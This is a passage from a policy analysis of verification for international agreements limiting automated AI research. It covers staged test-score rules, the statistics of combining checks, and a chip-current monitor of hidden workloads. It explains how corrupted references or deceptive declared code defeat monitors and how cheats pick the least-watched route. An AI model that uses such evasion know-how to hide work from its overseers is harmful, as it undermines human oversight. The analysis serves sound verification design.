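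IFP's plan to shift staff and computing once automated research crosses a risk threshold is an "if-then" rule. It is triggered by what AI is doing instead of the usual measure, how much computing a model took. People who doubt that automated research will ever speed up progress much could accept such a rule, because they don't expect anyone to reach the threshold. IFP leaves the numbers to later analysis. To confirm that a company had shifted its computing, someone would still need to audit how it uses its chips.

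Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two governments agree on warning signs that would trigger a pause in specified work, rather than negotiate how fast to develop AI. Wagman's examples draw on all three bases: unusual growth in the use of chips, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Wagman wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice. "Unusual" and "sharp" would need to be defined with numbers, because otherwise each government could decide that the other had reached the warning signs and that it had not.

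The two states that want to prevent unaided AI research could use a staged rule to deal with the uncertainty in test scores. Suppose they test every model above a compute threshold that is well below N. With a limit of 50% and the largest allowance for error worked out earlier, a developer can show compliance only with a score of 15% or less, and a rival can prove a violation only at about 60% or more. Practices can govern the range in between:

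| Score | What it proves | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 15% or less | The model is below the limit, even with a large allowance for missed ability | File the fingerprint and use the model normally |
| Between 15% and 60% | Neither side's case | Keep the model away from AI research, protect its weights and let both states test it again |
| 60% or more | The model is above the limit | Stop using the model and put the weights under joint guard or destroy them |

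The middle range is wide, so many models would fall into it. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof for these models. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. A model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon, so Righetti imagines a controlled trial with real beginners. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers show that their models are safe, though they admit that nobody can yet do this fully. The staged rule is a compromise that lets developers keep a doubtful model but not use it for the work that the two states fear.

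A staged design works only if every stage does. Suppose, using invented figures, that the compute threshold catches 90% of dangerous models, the tests flag 80% of those, and the required practices contain 90% of the ones flagged. The design then contains only about 65% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). The parties could estimate how many dangerous models the threshold misses by testing a random sample of models below it.

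### What does a second check add?

The parties can also use two different checks to look for the same violation. Suppose 1,000 companies and governments join an agreement and 10% of them cheat. Suppose also that one check flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest parties. It would flag 90 cheats and 45 honest parties, so two in three flags would be correct.

A second, independent check with the same error rates can make alarms more reliable or catch more cheats, depending on how the parties combine the two:

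| Rule for accusing a party | Cheats caught, out of 100 | Honest parties accused, out of 900 | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check raises an alarm | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Both checks raise an alarm | 81 | About 2 | 97% |
| Either check raises an alarm | 99 | About 88 | 53% |

Accusations are far more reliable if both checks must raise an alarm first, but 19 cheats escape instead of 10. This may suit an agreement that an accusation could end. If one missed violation could be disastrous, as with a hidden AI researcher, the parties should investigate whenever either check raises an alarm.

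The parties do not have to treat every alarm as an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation, a more intrusive check and a temporary pause of the data centre. If the parties use the second check only after the first has raised an alarm, 135 of the 1,000 undergo it. This gives the same result as running both checks on all 1,000 and requiring both alarms, but with much less disclosure.

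In a treaty between two states, the 10% is the verifier's initial estimate of the chance that the other side is cheating. If that estimate starts at 1%, one alarm raises it to only 15%, and two independent alarms raise it to 77%. If it starts at 50%, one alarm raises it to 95%. Two governments could therefore agree on the error rates and still disagree about whether the same alarm showed a violation.

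Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. An honest state that faces one check a month, with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the parties run two independent checks each month and require both to raise an alarm, the chance falls to 3%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that measures the electric current flowing into an AI chip and compares it with a reference for the declared work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden work and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a year of continuous use, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. With that many alarms, inspectors would need a second check to decide which ones to pursue.

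### When two checks fail together

The current monitor also failed without warning when its reference was corrupt. Suppose inspectors add another check that repeats part of the training from the developer's declared code and data. If the developer designed that code to conceal other work, and inspectors also used it to produce the monitor's reference, one deception can defeat both checks. The 81% and 99% detection rates in the table do not apply to a developer who can do this.

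Honest mistakes in shared records also make combining checks less useful. If half of each check's false alarms come from errors in the same records, both checks will wrongly flag about 23 honest parties instead of two, and the share of accusations that are correct will fall from 97% to 78%. If all the false alarms have the same cause, and both checks also catch the same cheats, the second check adds nothing.

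Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, from chip features to intelligence work. They describe the layers as "largely independent" and say each could work alone if fully developed. Independence is a reasonable aim, but some of the layers could fail together. Fear of punishment could both silence whistleblowers and make interviews useless. A false declaration could make both a power sensor and a partial re-run give misleading results. The parties should therefore prefer a second check that draws on different evidence, such as inspectors' chip counts or a former employee's account, even if its error rates are somewhat higher.

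Adding checks also helps only if they cover the route a cheat would take. Suppose the verifier would detect a falsified capability test 95% of the time, a misreported job in a known data centre 80% of the time and a hidden data centre 40% of the time. A cheat who knows this will build the hidden data centre. Detecting 99% of falsified tests would leave the cheat's chance of being caught at 40%, while detecting 60% of hidden data centres would raise it to 60%. The Iran deal capped both centrifuges and the uranium stockpile for a similar reason.

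Evidence from staff may be most useful where instruments are weakest. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about each kind of violation, and their list for hidden data centres is the longest.

A cheat might spread small violations over two routes to stay below the threshold of each check. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold at half the overall limit, so that two violations below their thresholds could not together exceed that limit.
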